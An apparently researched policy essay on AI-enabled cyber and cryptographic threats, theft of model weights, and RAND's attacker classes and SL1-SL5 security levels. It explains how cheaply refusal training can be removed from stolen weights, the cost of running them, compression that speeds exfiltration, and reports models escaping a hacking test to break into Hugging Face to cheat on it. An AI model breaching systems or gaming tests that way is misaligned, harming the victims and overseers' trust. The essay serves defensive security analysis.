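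Models have improved much since then. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, said of AI-enabled attacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes a similar letter in August, in which more than 100 companies warned that AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper and available to more attackers. Some of these companies sell AI or security products and stand to gain from the alarm, but the intelligence agencies know better than most what skilled hackers could already do.

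New kinds of attack are now a concern as well as scale. Those covered by OpenAI's Critical threshold would be useful even to an agency with good hackers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when Astra reached that threshold, OpenAI planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

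The strongest evidence that a model can find something states lack comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and government secrets private. An encrypted message is safe only while nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind it in a reasonable time. Intelligence agencies have for generations employed mathematicians to look for faster ways to solve these problems.

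Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two improved attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The findings announced in December were more serious. On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, and urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to newer cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses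 posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

These discoveries are easily confused with another that Anthropic had published that week, a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the newer methods. A US official told reporters that the NSA's warning was about something else, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

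Some government may already have known of the weaknesses that the AI companies found, since spy agencies have sometimes been ahead of public research in cryptography. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before American academics published them, and the agency kept this secret until 1997. The NSA knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers long before outside researchers announced it around 1990.

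The British reaction makes this less likely, at least for Britain. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC (part of GCHQ), as saying that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. His account suggests that a model found something that one of the world's best codebreaking agencies did not have, though an official might not admit it if his own agency had been using the weakness for years.

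The NSA's behaviour suggests the same. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. The NSA might have worried about China even if it already had the same results, so this is weaker evidence than Whitehouse's statement.

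Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". The strongest actors stand to gain the most here, which reverses the usual ranking. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A government that has stored years of intercepted messages could immediately use a new method to decrypt them, while a novice with the same method would have little to decrypt.

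In codebreaking, a shortcut discovered by a model adds to the resources a state already has and makes them more useful. These include large computers, intercepted traffic and analysts who know what to look for. A state with more of these resources therefore gains more from the model. This differs from the usual argument, in which a model replaces existing resources such as trained staff.

The two companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding them too. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. Whitehouse said such methods already protect about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. However, upgrading a system cannot protect messages copied before the upgrade. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030, so a state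 that found the same weaknesses in secret would have until then to use them.

Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected methods, so it remains unclear how serious the weaknesses are. The case shows that leading states cannot assume their own experts are ahead of the best models in every field, but it does not show that a state has used AI to break a code.

### Automated AI research and the balance of power

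Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on a broader version of this concern. The company lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. It measures AI research in particular partly because models are likely to be strong at it.

For this danger, a state's current skills matter less than how fast it can add to them. Suppose two rival states have equally excellent scientists, weapons and hackers, and one acquires models that double its rate of progress. After one year it is a year ahead of its rival at the old pace, and after three years it is three years ahead, even if its speed never increases again. This lead matters because deterrence depends on the states' relative capabilities. A state that could find and disable its rival's weapons, for instance, would have less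 reason to fear retaliation.

Faster research would not necessarily give a state a military advantage. New designs still need factories, testing and trained soldiers, and a rival may copy the results or buy similar models. Research in biology or materials also has to wait for experiments, however quickly a model can propose them. A one-year lead in AI might therefore give a state much less than a one-year lead in weapons.

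In February 2026 Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate such research. None of the 16 staff members it surveyed thought the model could replace even a junior researcher within three months, mainly because it could not manage a week of loosely defined work. But they estimated it made them between 30 and 700 per cent more productive, with a median of 100 per cent. Anthropic has since far surpassed that model, so the assessment is a poor guide to what AI could do by the end of the year.

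Anthropic notes that faster research could alter the balance of power within countries as well as between them. A government that used to need the cooperation of thousands of researchers and officials might need far fewer. The company sees some benefit in keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states in AI, but a lead does not restrain the government that holds it. For people living under that government, their own state may be the one most able to misuse a model.

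The argument that states already have what a model could offer therefore holds for leading states and known weapons. It is much weaker for states that lack a few specialists, and it offers little reassurance when a model can do something no state could do before.

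## Why a stolen model defeats the other safeguards

Most of a developer's safeguards against misuse work only when the developer runs the model, so a thief who runs a stolen copy avoids them. The espionage group that Anthropic caught using Claude in 2025 was accessing the model on Anthropic's servers. If the group had stolen the weights and run its own copy, Anthropic would have had no requests to inspect and no accounts to close.

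### What changes after a theft

Filters, account bans and monitoring stay with the developer when a model is stolen. In September 2026 Anthropic published cases of misuse that The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, among other places. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic could find such misuse partly because it oversees the system its models run on. Later fixes also reach only the hosted model. Anthropic could correct a setting that had switched off its filters for contractors, but a stolen copy has no such setting to correct.

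Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 show how much can depend on the filters. According to rud.is, they have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters. When those filters detect a hacking request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, so Fable 5's customers get roughly that model's level of help with hacking. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without any filters. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers.

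Removing a stolen model's trained refusals can be cheap. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites researchers who completely bypassed the safety training of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, with about $200 of rented computing power. Llama 2 is small and old, so the same work on a leading model would presumably cost more, though still very little compared with training one.

The paper argues that better refusal training can't make a leak harmless, because it would have to withstand every removal technique anyone ever invents. A hosted model's refusals only have to hold until the next update, but a stolen copy gets no updates, and the thief can make unlimited attempts to remove its refusals. Some stolen copies wouldn't even need this work, because Anthropic keeps versions of its models with reduced refusals, including those it used in the uplift trials.

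In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic conceded that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could also plausibly train the model further to restore the dangerous knowledge that Anthropic had filtered out of its training data. A novice probably could not, because this would require finding the missing material and judging which of it was correct. But a capable thief would need to do this only once and could then pass the retrained model to others.

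The developer also can't recall the stolen copy. A court can order the people who have it to delete it, but only if someone can identify them, and nobody can check that they kept no duplicate.

Bengio and colleagues observe that theft brings the risks of open-weight models without the precautions a developer might take before publishing one. A developer that plans to publish a model can test it and hold back the most dangerous version, whereas a thief takes whatever is on the server, which may be a model unavailable to customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported on one such model at Anthropic.

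### What a thief still needs

A file of weights does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware. How much hardware depends mainly on the model's size, which the leading companies usually keep secret. The estimate below is for a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. It rests on these assumptions:

- all the parameters have to fit in the memory of specialised AI chips;
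- the running model needs a quarter more memory for its working data;
- each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, costs $30,000 to buy and rents for $3 an hour.

The thief can also choose how precisely to store each parameter. Using fewer bytes makes the model smaller but can make its answers worse.

| Storage per parameter | Memory needed | Chips | Cost to buy the chips | Cost to rent them for 30 days |
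|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2,500 GB | 32 | $960,000 | $69,000 |
| 1 byte | 1,250 GB | 16 | $480,000 | $35,000 |
| Half a byte | 625 GB | 8 | $240,000 | $17,000 |

These prices leave out servers, electricity and the engineers needed to make the chips work together on a model that came without instructions. A successful criminal group could probably afford all this, and so could Anthropic's hypothetical team with millions of dollars.

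Renting by the hour makes a single project much cheaper. Two hours a day for ten weeks is 140 hours, which costs about $6,700 in the one-byte case. A lone attacker might be able to afford that, though he would still need the technical skill and a company willing to rent to him. He would need only an account if somebody else were already running a stolen copy and selling access.

Running the model becomes expensive for a thief who wants it to do a lot of work at once, as a state or a rival company would. In the one-byte case, a thousand copies need 16,000 chips, which cost $480 million at the assumed price.

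A stolen copy also becomes outdated, because the thief doesn't get later versions. This matters a lot to a state that wants to keep up with the leading developer, but much less to someone who only needs a model good enough to help with one known weapon.

### How a copy could reach a novice

Developers attach weight security to thresholds about novices, which seems odd because novices have almost no chance of stealing a well-guarded model. At its threshold about people with a basic technical background, an older version of Anthropic's policy required both safeguards against misuse and security against theft by non-state attackers. In the current version, Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" at the same threshold.

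The novice and the thief can be different people, or the same people with uneven skills. A criminal group may be expert at breaking into networks but know nothing about virology, so it counts as a novice in biological weapons. Few criminal groups want to cause mass death, but if a sect like Aum Shinrikyo recruited good hackers, it would have both the skill to steal a model and the wish to misuse it.

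More often, presumably, the thief would want money or publicity, and would sell or publish the copy. Once a copy is public, strangers can do the technical work that a novice could not. They can remove the model's refusals, get it running and charge for access, much as the NCSC expects criminals to do with tools built on existing models.

A state could also give a copy of the model to a proxy. It would then have little control over what the proxy did, and other governments might retaliate if they traced an attack back to the state. A state therefore seems more likely to take this risk to help a proxy with hacking than to help it build a weapon that could start a pandemic.

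A second thief may also steal the copy from the first, who probably guards it less well than the developer did. Even the NSA lost control of its hacking tools.

For each of these routes, the chance that a theft leads to an attack that would otherwise have failed is a product of four steps:

chance of theft × chance that the copy reaches someone who wants to attack × chance that this person gets it running without safeguards × chance that its help turns failure into success

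The chance of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Security lowers the chance of theft. Once the model is stolen, the developer can do little, and stopping the remaining steps depends on others, such as police who might catch a seller or laboratory suppliers who might refuse an order.

Security can also lower the second factor indirectly, by changing which thieves succeed. The next table uses invented figures to compare weak security with better security that stops most criminals but few states.

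| Invented case | Chance of theft per year, weak → better security | Chance that the copy then reaches a would-be attacker | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and other non-state thieves | 10% → 1% | 30% | 3% → 0.3% |
| States | 10% → 8% | 3% | 0.3% → 0.24% |
| Total, ignoring overlap | 20% → 9% | – | 3.3% → 0.54% |

Better security cuts the chance of theft by a little more than half, but it cuts the chance that a copy reaches a would-be attacker by five-sixths, because it mostly stops thieves who would sell or publish the model. A state would usually rather keep a stolen model to itself, so security that can't stop the best state hackers may still be a sensible requirement at a capability threshold concerned with misuse by novices.

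Suppose also that the would-be attacker has a 50% chance of getting the model running, and that the model adds one percentage point to his chance of starting an epidemic. The yearly chance of such an epidemic is then about 1 in 6,000 with weak security and 1 in 37,000 with better security. These chances are small, but at Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, they amount to about 410 and 70 expected deaths a year. A published copy could reach more than one attacker, which would raise both figures.

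The example depends heavily on the assumption that states keep stolen models to themselves. If carelessness and proxies made states' copies as likely to spread as criminals' copies, the chance of a copy reaching an attacker would fall from 6 to only 2.7 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining risk would come from thefts by states, so a developer worried only about novices would still need security against states.

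### Anthropic's two theft scenarios

In its February report, Anthropic considered two ways theft could help someone make a known weapon. The attacker could steal the weights for private use, or could use a version without safeguards that a thief had made fairly widely available. Anthropic thought both were less likely than an attacker getting past its filters with a publicly known jailbreak.

It doubts the private theft because stealing the weights would be very hard for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. For known weapons, the exception for states matters less than it might seem, because a leading state that stole a model for its own use would seldom need help with such a weapon. The exception for insiders is more troubling, because an engineer who knows exactly where the weights are may be a complete novice at biology and may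 know people with more experience in it.

Anthropic adds that for a stolen model to spread more widely, the thief would have to make it generally available without the company noticing and shutting it down. Anthropic removed some details of this argument from the public version. The argument is fairly convincing for a website that sells access to the model, since customers must be able to find the site and it needs enough chips to serve them, but much less convincing if people pass the model to one another as a file.

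A quiet sale to a single buyer falls between the two scenarios, because the attacker is not the thief but the model never becomes widely available. Anthropic does not discuss this case in the published text, although it withheld one other scenario entirely.

It does discuss a similar trade in secret jailbreaks, and argues that the attacker would have to be among a select group of buyers and risk being exposed by a large black-market purchase. Both points also apply to stolen weights. A criminal selling a stolen model has no easy way to find the rare buyer who wants to start an epidemic, and would probably be afraid to deal with him. A state that wanted to arm a proxy would not have this difficulty, since it would already know the recipient.

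Anthropic does not need any of these arguments for its weaker models, because it believes those models would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. Theft of a weaker model would hurt the company's business, but theft becomes a serious danger to the public only when the model is capable enough to make attackers more dangerous.

### The case for keeping weights from states

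Suppose a state stole a model and guarded the copy perfectly. The chance of the copy reaching a novice would be zero, which would make the product for that route zero. There would still be strong reasons to prevent the theft.

Theft of a model's weights can erase a country's lead in AI. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's readiness for threats from AI, describes a scenario in which another state steals the weights of a very powerful American model. A country whose best model was a year behind could catch up as soon as it got the stolen one running.

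How much it could then do would depend on its chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked comments in which Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could give him only 16,000. He was not talking about theft, but a shortage like this might make theft attractive to a state. If those chips had as much memory as the ones assumed above, 16,000 of them could run about a thousand copies of a trillion-parameter model, though they would be far too few to train it.

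A thief running a thousand copies of a stolen model may still be well behind the model's owner. Transformer adds that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times DeepSeek's total effective computing power. A state that steals a model can match its quality at once, but it would need more chips to get as much work from the model as its rival does.

A stolen copy would also let a state secretly use the model and any abilities the developer withholds from customers. For instance, the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December were unreleased. A state that stole one of them might be able to repeat the search and keep the results to itself.

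Theft is most dangerous for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic's recommendations for that threshold cover theft by teams backed by the most powerful states. In the earlier example of two equal states, the one whose models doubled its rate of progress was a year ahead after one year. If its rival stole those models at that point and had enough chips to use them fully, the lead would stop growing. Both states would then advance at twice the old speed and have less time to test what they built.

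Some people might welcome a state's theft of a model. A government that fears domination by a rival would see the theft as restoring a balance of power, and strong security at American companies does nothing to restrain the American government. This is a serious objection to treating every theft by a state as a loss for the world, but it assumes that the thief would use the model at least as carefully as the developer did. A government that has stolen a model in secret has no outside reviewer and no published policy to follow.

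Anthropic would set the strength of security by the strongest plausible attackers, of any nationality, who are not bound by a credible safety regime covering the whole industry. On this view, actors who had accepted such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, so even rival countries could worry much less about theft if they were under the same enforceable rules. Agreeing on those rules would probably be harder than guarding the weights, though.

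For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society identified and ranked the most important work in AI security. They ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets first. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI companies face threats from states that no company can deal with alone. Some of them work for a firm that sells security services to AI developers, but governments would have to carry out a national deterrence strategy, and it would not obviously bring the firm business.

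### Leaks and thefts so far

The best-known loss of a model's weights was the leak of Meta's LLaMA. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later, somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network, and a link appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. At Meta's request, two websites removed material that helped people get the model, but copies kept circulating. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

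The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of the trillion assumed above, and the smaller ones ran on fairly cheap hardware. The leak is good evidence of how quickly weights spread. No known catastrophe followed, but LLaMA was far weaker than today's leading models, so we can infer little from that about how much harm a more capable model would do.

RAND counts one certain case, LLaMA, and arguably a second, Mistral, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. LLaMA's leaker was probably someone who had received the weights legitimately or knew someone who had. The chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed a leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A developer can't prevent this kind of leak just by keeping hackers out of its network.

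Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of model weight theft by December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. But there have been serious intrusions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. According to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, Hugging Face said the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. It did not report a theft of weights.

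InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used Claude Opus 5 to get into OpenAI's internal systems and take over current employees' accounts. They needed less than three days and spent under $3,000 on the model. They reported the flaws to OpenAI, which fixed the problem within 14 hours and paid them $6,500.

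InfoCity does not suggest that the researchers reached any weights, and access to an employee's account may fall far short of what is needed to steal a file of a terabyte or more. But three people with a rented model got further into a leading AI company than its security staff could have intended. The researchers reported how they got in, which a hostile group would not have done.

The lack of confirmed thefts is more reassuring about criminals than about states. A criminal group that stole a leading model would probably try to sell it, publish it or blackmail the company, and any of these could expose the theft. A state would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. If the public learned of nine in ten criminal thefts within a year but only one in ten thefts by states, a year without news of a theft would be strong evidence that no criminal had succeeded but almost no evidence about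 states.

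## How model weights could be stolen, and what stops it

A claim that a model is secure against theft means little unless it specifies the attacker, because measures that stop a criminal may not stop an intelligence agency. Much of the vocabulary for describing attackers comes from RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, which draws on interviews with 32 experts and published accounts of past attacks. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and described five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop attackers in the class with the same number.

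### Five classes of attacker

A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), repeats the definitions of the five classes. The budgets are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
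| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, with skills in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

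The classes describe operations, so one state can appear in two of them. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. How strong an attack a company faces depends partly on how much a state wants its model.

The budget rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4, compared with a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. But an OC4 attacker also has advantages that a criminal group can't easily buy, such as legal protection at home and the power to intercept communications. The budget also excludes whatever the state built for earlier operations, such as a way into a widely used program, which it can use again at little extra cost.

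RAND's OC3 category awkwardly combines insiders with criminal syndicates. A disgruntled engineer has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but may already have access to the weights. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only partly.

### The 38 methods of attack

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Four are mainly digital: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login details, defeating the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a poorly protected extra copy of the weights. A fifth covers AI-specific weaknesses, such as flaws in machine-learning software. The other four are unusual ways of reaching data or networks (eavesdropping, for example), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion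 and planting a spy among job applicants.

RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the great majority of these methods, though not necessarily against AI companies. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a company with flawless software can still lose its weights through an engineer who takes a bribe.

The experts also estimated how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance (RAND, 2024).

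These figures are the chances that an attack brings the thief closer to the weights, not the chances of stealing them, and they assume that the target is an average technology company with only basic security. A real theft would usually combine several methods, which widens the gap between weak and strong attackers. If a theft took five steps, and the amateur had a chance of exactly 20 per cent at each and the state 80 per cent, the amateur would complete all five about once in 3,000 attempts and the state about once in three.

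Weak attackers can partly make up for this by being numerous. If ten amateurs each had an independent 15 per cent chance of succeeding at one step, there would be an 80 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. In practice they might all fail for the same reason, such as relying on a flaw that the company had already fixed.

The estimates for weak attackers may now be too low, because AI agents have become much better at hacking. An earlier RAND study found that people with AI help did not do significantly better on a set of hacking exercises, and almost never solved the harder ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each of the same exercises in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, without expert instructions.

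Such exercises have a known solution and usually nobody defending the target, so they are easier than breaking into a company. However, the three researchers who got into OpenAI's internal systems in September 2026 took less than three days and spent less than $3,000. They were professionals, but their time and spending would fit within OC2. If AI lets one person do the work of ten, a company that judges attackers by their budgets will prepare for the wrong class of attacker.

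### The five security levels

RAND describes an example of the protection needed at each level, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Most amateurs | Standard commercial security products, controlled access, a second check at login |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Weights kept only on servers, good practice throughout the company, outside reviews |
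| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central stores, software that makes copying difficult, an insider programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or special tamperproof hardware, armed guards, nobody working alone, eight layers |

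SL2 does not cover insiders, so a company at that level may be fairly safe from opportunistic hackers but still exposed to any engineer with a grievance.

A layer of security counts as independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of defeating each layer. Two layers would let through one attack in 4, four layers one in 16, and eight layers one in 256. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, and eight layers that one administrator can switch off amount to a single layer.

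The largest practical step is from SL3 to SL4, where the aim changes from stopping criminals to stopping states. A company can reach SL3 largely by choosing good products, hiring well and restricting its staff. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, because a state may know of many flaws their makers have not discovered. The company has to build its most important protections into specialised hardware, which may mean changing how its data centres work. RAND doubted that a cloud provider's standard service would be enough.

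At SL3 the security team needs at least one person with direct experience of hackers as capable as a state's, and at SL4 it needs at least ten. The team must also be able to overrule product managers and company leaders. Eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond any attacker below OC4, so a company that had prepared only for criminals might not have considered them.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the measures at SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company's claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 would therefore be harder to judge.

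SL3 may be enough for a developer worried mainly about criminals passing a stolen model to novices, but not for one whose model could automate AI research.

### The main defences

Many of RAND's most urgent recommendations are fairly ordinary, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access. In 2024, RAND thought developers could carry out most of them within about a year, though the leading companies had not yet fully implemented them.

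Each extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target, and researchers may make copies for convenience. At SL3, the weights stay in a few central stores. Copying them in full, for example to set up a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make such copies, and no more than 50 should work directly with the weights on an isolated network. Some experts thought weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

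Much of this conflict disappears if people can do their work without being able to copy the weights. Most employees need only a model's answers, so the company can give them an interface that accepts and returns text. Researchers who study or retrain the model need more access, and an interface that looks harmless in a single use may leak the whole model over many uses. RAND found that many existing tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings gave full access to the weights, so stricter security would mean replacing those tools or using them only on an isolated network.

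The code that controls these interfaces also needs protection. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to it. SL4 adds a waiting period of about 24 hours, so that a thief who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk or moving between machines. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder who controls the machine might copy them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Before sending the weights, the developer's system can check a cryptographic proof of which chip will receive them and what software that chip is running. The weights enter a protected area of the chip encrypted, and the key to them never leaves that area. An approved program then decrypts the weights, computes an answer and releases only the answer.

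The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was important, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on a separate processor, and manufacturers don't claim that the protection withstands physical attacks. New security features take years to design into a chip, so AI companies have to approach the manufacturers long before they need the features.

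Whatever hardware protects the weights, the people who run it still have to be trusted. An insider programme at SL3 includes background checks, repeated screening of people with sensitive access, and an easy way for employees to report concerns. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Encouraging colleagues to report such behaviour should help, but in most cases there may have been nothing obvious to report.

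A thief may also find it easier to break in through a supplier than to attack the developer. SL3 requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to match the developer's security. SL4 requires a thorough review of every program before it runs on a device with access to the weights. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail such a review because each relies on so many other pieces of software.

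Isolation removes the connection that most remote attackers need. At SL5, the stored weights sit on a network with no link to the outside world, except where customers' use of the model requires one. This defence is strong but incomplete. Stuxnet got into an Iranian plant whose control systems had no internet connection, and RAND includes reaching isolated networks among the 38 attack methods it lists.

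A company can't reliably judge its own security. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the company's code and an employee's login details, so that it can test what an insider could do. By SL4, the team needs experience of dealing with foreign intelligence services. The company also runs software inside the protected store that continually tries to get out.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for the most demanding security tests as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. Some of the authors work for a firm that sells such tests, but RAND had reached a similar view of outside testing two years earlier. The experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth, so they evidently regarded neither problem as solved.

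### Limiting outgoing data

Unlike many valuable secrets, the weights of a leading model are too large to email. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending this takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, but about 93 days at one megabit (a million bits) a second. Physically limiting the connection's speed therefore gives defenders more time to discover a theft, even if the thief has already got past every other defence.

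RAND suggests much tighter limits. In one example for SL3, a server that lets researchers run their own programs on the weights returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. For SL4, it suggests that all connections from a protected store might together send at most, say, 5 per cent of the weights' size a year.

The calculation is weaker if an attacker can compress the weights first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced a small model to about one bit per parameter with little loss of accuracy. The same compression would shrink the one-terabyte file to roughly an eighth of its size.

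| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time at an eighth of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 12 days |
| 5 per cent of the original file a year | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 36 years |

It is uncertain how well such strong compression would work on a leading model, which has hundreds of times as many parameters. RAND had already advised companies to assume that the useful part of a model is no more than a tenth of the size of the file, partly because a thief might benefit from stealing only some of the weights. On that assumption, a company that wants 20 years of protection must set its limit at 0.5 per cent of the file a year instead of 5 per cent.

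A patient thief may be willing to wait, but a longer transfer is more likely to be noticed. If a company has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the transfer on any given day, the thief has an 89 per cent chance of finishing a 12-day transfer unnoticed and a 39 per cent chance of finishing a 93-day one. A limit that stretches the transfer over 20 years depends much less on detection, because the model will be far out of date before the transfer ends. A limit that stretches it over two and a half years gives less protection, since even an outdated model might help someone make a known weapon.

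All this assumes that the weights leave through the network. Somebody who carries them out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold several terabytes, avoids the limit entirely, so companies also need searches, guards and bans on personal devices. At SL5, RAND caps everything that leaves the isolated network, including drives and paper, at 50 gigabytes a month. One terabyte could still get out in 20 months at that rate, so the protection also depends on the people who have to approve each transfer.

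A public service, however, has to send out a lot of data to be useful. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages, or 5,000 words, a day. That is 30 kilobytes at six bytes a word. Ten million such users would receive 300 gigabytes a day, so the service would legitimately send out a terabyte every three or four days. Under RAND's illustrative limit of 5 per cent a year, a store holding the one-terabyte model could serve only about 4,600 such users.

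RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would do little to stop thieves and a lot of harm to legitimate use. Both views can be right about different parts of a company. A terabyte of data rarely needs to leave a store that holds a model for training or research, but a popular chatbot sends out that much all the time.

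A company that offers its model to the public has to check the content of what it sends as well as the amount, since a thief might hide stolen data among ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks the model's answers for hidden data. In one scenario, this lengthens the theft from two days to more than a year. The check only detects theft unless the company also withholds answers that fail it. It also doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and the paper presents it as one part of a larger defence.

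### What SL5 would require

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It did not think products already on sale could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. One of the main things missing was a sealed device that could hold the weights and answer requests but could not release the weights. Such devices already protect cryptographic keys, which are tiny. RAND knew of none for AI models, whose weights must be spread over many chips that constantly exchange data.

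RAND thought the most advanced measures might take about five years to develop and would probably need help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

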